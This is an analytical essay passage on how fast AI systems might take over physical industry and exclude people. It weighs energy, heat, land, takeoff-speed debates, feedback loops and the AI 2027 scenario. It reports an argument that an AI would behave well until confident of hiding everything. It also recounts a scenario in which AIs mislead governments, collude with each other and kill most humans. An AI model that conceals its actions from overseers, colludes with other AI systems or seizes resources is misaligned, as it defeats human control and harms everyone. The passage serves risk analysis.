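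People get less warning than the table suggests if growth speeds up. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every third doubling, as in the learning-curve example, data centres would match human energy use after about five years and reach the 1% mark eight months later. With steady yearly doubling, getting from human energy use to the 1% mark takes six years.

An estimate based on the whole economy gives a similar date. Energy use would have to double about six times to go from 20 to 1,200 terawatts, and the first doublings are slow because the economy has to change its mix of industries. If energy use grew like electricity in Binder's model, it would reach 1,200 terawatts about ten to thirteen years after full automation. By Binder's estimate, giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose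 in step with output, an economy just large enough for that would be fewer than three doublings from 1,200 terawatts, the 1% mark.

### Why temperatures would lag behind the machines

The table shows how long it would take to reach a given rate of heating. The warming would come later, mainly because oceans take a long time to heat up. An extra 2.4 watts per square metre would warm the upper 70 metres of the ocean by only about a third of a degree in the first year. If machines doubled every day and then stopped at the 1% mark, people would hardly notice a change in temperature that month.

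But the delay would not protect people for long if the machines didn't stop. Warming the upper ocean by 12°C in a year takes about 80 watts per square metre, which the machines would reach five doublings after the 1% mark, or five weeks later at one doubling a week. Land also heats faster than the sea, and the places closest to the machines would become unlivable first.

Balbi and Lingam found that if a civilisation's energy use grew by about 1% a year, its planet could become uninhabitable within about a thousand years. Energy use would double about fourteen times over that period. An industry that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in about fourteen years.

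### How solar power, land and fossil fuels change the answer

Solar panels can add less heat than other power sources, as Freitas's solar-powered machines would, but how much less depends on the surface they cover. In a sunny place that gets an average of 200 watts per square metre, Binder's thin panels deliver about 40 watts. Bright sand reflects perhaps 35% of sunlight and a panel about 10%, so a panel on sand absorbs an extra 50 watts per square metre, more than the 40 watts it delivers. Over dark forest or sea, a panel would add almost no extra heat.

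AI systems that wanted to avoid heating the planet would thus have a reason to put panels on forests or the sea instead of deserts. Panels on farmland would add an intermediate amount of heat, about 20 watts per square metre, but people would lose the food grown there. The AI systems could also offset the heat absorbed by dark panels by covering other land with reflective material, but this would take still more land.

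Supplying 20 terawatts of solar power would take about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. The Sahara could supply about 360 terawatts, and 1,200 terawatts would take an area as large as Africa, or about twice the world's cropland. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder calculates that covering all land with solar panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts. A solar industry that already covered an area the size of Africa would therefore run out of land after just over two more doublings.

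Shortages of materials might stop growth earlier. Binder's design would need more caesium than today's known reserves once capacity reached about 100 terawatts, and more tin than known reserves at about 1,000 terawatts. Other designs might not need caesium.

Once land was scarce, the machines' owners could easily outbid farmers. The fifth of a hectare that feeds one person would generate about 80 kilowatts if it were covered with solar panels. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the panels would supply machines with about 800 times as much power as the person gets from the food. The owners would have little reason to pay more for fields while empty desert remained. Once the desert was used up, only law, force or some concern for people would keep the fields growing food.

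Burning fossil fuels adds carbon dioxide as well as heat. People now emit about 37 billion tonnes of it a year from fossil fuels, and every trillion tonnes warms the Earth by about 0.45°C. If total energy use doubled every year with the same mix of fuels, the carbon dioxide would add a degree of warming in about five and a half years. Energy use would then be 40 times today's, and the heat from it would eventually add slightly more than another degree.

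Carbon dioxide builds up in the air for as long as fossil fuels are burning, so with slower growth it matters more than heat. Monthly doubling would leave much less time for this buildup, and heat would be the greater danger. Binder expects vast emissions long before fossil fuel reserves are gone, so running out of fuel would not prevent the damage.

Atmospheric oxygen, which runs down in Critch's stories, would last much longer. Binder's table lists about 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in coal, oil and gas. Burning all of it would use up about 2% of the oxygen in the air. People would lose a livable climate, and probably their farmland, well before they had trouble breathing.

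The machines might also leave Earth. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the heat limit would push industry into space, where sunlight and minerals are more plentiful and computer chips work just as well. That would help people only if the move began early enough. Rockets and orbital factories take time to build, and an AI system that stopped to build them could fall behind one that kept expanding on Earth.

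### What data centres already take from other people

Data centres used less than 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, but they had already raised some households' bills. The clearest case is PJM, a power market that serves about 65 million people in the eastern United States. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available at times of high demand. This price rose in one auction from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres. The Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that the average household's bill would rise by about $16 a month in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland.

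New demand does not always raise electricity prices. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Bills are most likely to jump where demand grows faster than companies can build power stations, and a race for resources would make demand grow that fast almost everywhere.

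AI companies can quickly outbid other buyers when supply cannot keep up, as has happened with memory chips. In December 2025 the chipmaker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, and concentrate on larger customers such as data centres. A month later the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise by more than half in one quarter. More expensive laptops do not exclude people from anything they need to survive, but food or fuel prices could rise in the same way if machines needed the inputs used to produce them.

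American data centres still use a small share of the country's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, roughly what 600,000 Americans use at home. The power stations that supplied them used about twelve times as much. But a large data centre can be a serious problem for a dry town with one small reservoir.

People and the companies they run still decide all these cases. Regulators decide how much of a new power line households pay for, and chipmakers choose their customers. Governments can also refuse to supply data centres with power. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin for several years from around the start of 2022, when data centres were using about 14% of the country's electricity. A Texas law of 2025 requires new data centres and other very large users to let the grid operator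 cut their power in an emergency, so that homes can keep theirs.

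## How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

People can regulate data centres only while they control the machines inside them. The speed of AI progress affects when people might lose that control and how much automated industry would exist by then. A sudden leap in AI could cause people to lose control sooner but leave the AI with few robots. After slower progress, AI systems might take over a world in which machines already do most physical work.

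### A test for gradual takeoff

Under the test Christiano proposed in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He predicted a gradual takeoff, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

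Even a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles in four years, would be faster than any growth in history. It would require growth of 19% a year, whereas output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists past doublings since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took about 15.

Daniel Kokotajlo checked for the research project AI Impacts whether growth had ever accelerated too suddenly to pass a test like Christiano's. He found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, though records from that time are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had shrunk between 1100 and 1300,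 so part of that growth was recovery. The last 5,000 years therefore favour Christiano's view, though they contain only a few great accelerations, and none involved workers that anyone could copy.

A participant in the forum discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* used arithmetic to find the boundary between the two kinds of takeoff. Suppose AI can do any job, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced only 1/81 as much as people, so total output almost doubled in that time. A little growth in human output would complete the doubling, and takeoff would barely count as gradual.

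More generally, if AI output grows r-fold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 1/(r − 2) as much as people do. The table assumes that human output stays constant.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | twice human output | 185% |
| 3-fold | equal to human output | 98% |
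| 5-fold | a third of human output | 33% |
| 10-fold | an eighth of human output | 12.5% |
| 25-fold | 4% of human output | 4% |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if current trends continue until AI does as much research as people, AI research effort will then be growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Research effort measures thinking, and nothing suggests that steel or electricity production could grow that fast. If AI's economic output did grow as fast as its research effort, people watching the economy would get almost no warning.

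### Why Yudkowsky expects no gradual phase

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds are presumably an exaggeration, since he also spoke of an AI consuming the solar system over a few days. However, he did not expect several years of rapid growth first.

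Part of his case was that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from getting regulators' permission to sell it. AI might also be able to drive cars or build houses but not be allowed to. Output would then grow normally until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules.

He also thought that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities improved smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, because people might catch it. Once it was confident of hiding everything, it could act without that risk. Self-improvement might have a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but grows if each leads to 1.001.

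His favourite example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution made fairly small changes to an ape's brain, and the resulting species could build nuclear power plants. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so it could easily have missed a small change that would have made them much better at it. He argued that AI companies are looking for such changes and would probably find them early, while the benefits were still modest.

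Christiano expected AI to make AI research twice as fast before making it a hundred times as fast. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three months. He estimated that once AI's output matched people's, AI would take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful. He said AI could help improve factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, among other things. He thought some governments would refuse to allow these, but probably not all of them would.

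If regulation keeps AI out of factories and building sites until AI takes over, as Yudkowsky argues, the AI that takes over will have very few robots. It could then exclude people quickly only if it had another way to build things. Yudkowsky assumes that it would, because the AI he describes improves itself and then develops nanotechnology. Without nanotechnology, the AI in his scenario would depend on people for years.

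Even gradual progress would not guarantee plenty of robots. Christiano did not expect steel production to be rising by the time companies were spending trillions of dollars on AI research, because he thought manufacturers would be using their new capacity to make computers.

### How industry could grow gradually after a sudden leap in AI

Christiano's test measures output, so slow factories can make takeoff look gradual even if AI improves overnight. In Binder's model, AI can suddenly do all work, but electricity takes 2.4 to 4.3 years to double under the more favourable assumptions and another 1.4 to 2.3 years to double again. If total output followed electricity, it would double within about four years before it doubled within one year, which is a gradual takeoff by Christiano's test.

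The test can also give the opposite result. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and output begins doubling every year soon afterwards. Takeoff would count as gradual only if the world economy started growing by nearly 20% a year almost immediately, and there is no sign of that as of October 2026. The sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time the economy has to double first, so it is better to ask separately how fast AI is improving and how much industry it could run.

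### Three feedback loops

According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), AI could speed up its own development by writing better AI software, designing better computer chips, or building and running the factories that make the chips. Each would create a feedback loop, because the resulting AI would be better at the same work.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI would take over | Longest delay | Chance that progress would keep accelerating | Possible improvement |
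|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to change factories and make enough new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a chip factory | 80% | 100,000-fold using energy on Earth |

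The last column shows how much each loop might increase effective computing power, which combines the number and speed of chips with the efficiency of the software. The percentages are for each loop by itself and leave out regulation and war.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can easily collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on skills that experts pass on to apprentices. They expect chip production to come last because it needs advanced robots and a huge variety of physical work.

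The software loop's acceleration depends largely on whether doubling the research effort, with the same number of chips, would at least double the quality of the algorithms, a question raised in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If it would, AI companies could run twice as many AI researchers on their existing chips, and those researchers would find the next improvement at least as quickly.

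Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took three months.

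| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | over 4,000 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | under 8 months |

The range therefore runs from a loop that fizzles out almost at once to one that transforms AI in less than a year. Even the fast results leave out the time it takes to train new models. Because of that delay and the limited supply of chips, Davidson and colleagues now think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom once raised. Even in an aggressive model they cite, takeoff takes months.

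The physical loop is slower but more likely to sustain itself. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, even if nobody improves the design. Any improvement in the technology then speeds up growth, unless scarce materials slow it down. This seems to be what Forethought means when it says the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for industry than for software.

A thousandfold improvement in software would not itself produce more motors, but AI could use it to control robots better or to design factories that take less time to build. Davidson and colleagues think a large enough software explosion would considerably shorten the delays in chip production. In their more gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough to make AI far superhuman, and that happens only after a long expansion of industry. They consider both scenarios fairly plausible.

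A software explosion could leave one country, or even one company, far ahead of everyone else. Industrial expansion would produce more rivals because it would involve chipmakers, miners and power companies in many countries. A race for resources is therefore more likely if AI systems become powerful gradually, and by then plenty of robots might already exist.

### Four combinations of AI progress and robots

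Loss of control is the point after which people can no longer stop or redirect the AI systems. The table gives rough times from that point until exclusion, based on doubling times from Binder and Forethought and on Lee's expectations for robots. "Few" means roughly today's number of robots, and "many" means enough to run most of the world's industry.

| AI progress | Robots at loss of control | How the AI systems would expand | Time until exclusion |
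|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Few | Direct human workers while building robots, or develop a new technology | 5–13 years, or perhaps months with small self-copying machines |
| Fast | Many | Take over automated factories and redesign them | A few months to 3 years |
| Gradual | Few | Depend on people until robots slowly improve | 10–50 years |
| Gradual | Many | Expand factories that already run without people | A few months to 6 years |

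If AI progresses quickly while robots are still few, the AI systems would start with roughly 100,000 humanoids. If each robot did the work of four people, a billion of them could replace all the world's workers. Reaching a billion would take about 13 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling a year. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of production, it would take a little under six years. The AI systems could probably manage with fewer robots by giving up work that only benefits people, so five years seems possible.

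If many robots already existed, the AI systems would need far less growth. Suppose automated industry already used about 20 terawatts when people lost control, as much energy as humanity uses now. After six more doublings, its waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This would take six years at one doubling a year. A sudden leap in AI might cut the doubling time to six months, so that the expansion took three years, or even to one month, so that it took six months. People could lose their land or electricity even sooner, because the AI systems would no longer need human workers and could take what they wanted.

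Gradual progress with few robots is closest to what Lee expects, because nothing would suddenly make robots good enough to replace human workers. The range in the table runs from ten years, which is how long he thinks mass production might take once a good enough robot exists, to fifty years, his median estimate for self-sufficient AI.

Exclusion could come at similar dates by very different paths. If AI leapt ahead in 2028 while robots were scarce, exclusion might come between 2033 and 2041. If people kept control until 2036 but had automated most industry by then, it might come between 2036 and 2042. In the first case, people would have only two years to prevent the loss of control, but the AI systems would need their labour for years afterwards. In the second, people would have ten years to prevent it but very little bargaining power afterwards.

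The many-robot cases show a risk of gradual progress. Governments would have longer to test AI systems and agree on rules, but companies would spend the same years building the industry that AI systems would need to do without people. High prices might also cut some people off from resources before anyone lost control of the AI systems, in which case the last row's "few months" would be too long.

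### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

AI now does much of the work of developing AI, but the process as a whole has not sped up nearly as much. The best-known measure of what AI can do is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over five hours for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A subsequent correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

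METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says horizons have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month of about 170 hours in 14 months. But the tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can program for a month may still be unable to repair a pump. The trend is good evidence that the software loop could begin soon, but very weak evidence about when robots could run a mine.

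Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it used its own models to make the 26% rating. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still choose the priorities.

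The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster research can go. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old pace, Anthropic's research would be only about 35% faster. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half the time the research takes. That fits Anthropic's finding that there has been no sustained twofold speed-up. Researchers who hand work to AI can spend more time on the rest, which could increase the gain unless they are already waiting for experiments or computing power.

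The quality of the research is also uncertain. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished academic papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that writing code is easier for AI than judging whether an experiment answers the question.

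Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. r could still be above 1, because the estimates of r apply to research done entirely by AI, and people still do much of the research. The feedback could become self-sustaining when AI takes over the remaining tasks, even if AI never gets better at the tasks it already does.

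For industry, faster AI progress changes the likely order of events more than the speed of construction. AI that wrote all its own software could still have to wait for a chip factory to be built. The combination of very capable AI and few robots now looks more likely, because software research is becoming automated while most robots still do simple jobs.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes this combination in detail. In the scenario, AI that programs better than any person arrives in March 2027 and speeds up AI research until superintelligence exists by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, people have lost control by then without realising it. The American and Chinese AI systems persuade their governments to let them build robot factories in special economic zones, and later make a deal with each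 other instead of fighting.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and spread across much of the ocean. The AI then expands into places where people live and, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone because they are in the way. People are therefore excluded about two and a half years after the loss of control, half the lowest estimate in the table for a fast leap with few robots and no new self-copying technology.

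In the scenario, the industry makes about a million robots a month roughly a year after superintelligence arrives, because superintelligence directs human workers and converts existing factories. That is 12 million a year, slightly more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after a surge in demand, although their study assumes ordinary managers. Manufacturers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, or just over 5,000 a month. Reaching a million a month would take between seven and eight more doublings, which would happen by about the middle of 2030 if output kept doubling every six months.

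Current robot production does not refute the scenario, because the scenario's surge begins only in 2028. But the scenario depends on superintelligence achieving in about a year what would take nearly four on the present trend. The software forecast is easier to compare with the record. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, which is compatible with Anthropic's failure to find a sustained twofold speed-up. The software forecast could therefore be roughly right even if the robots arrive several years late. In that case, people would spend those years under the control of AI systems that still needed their labour.
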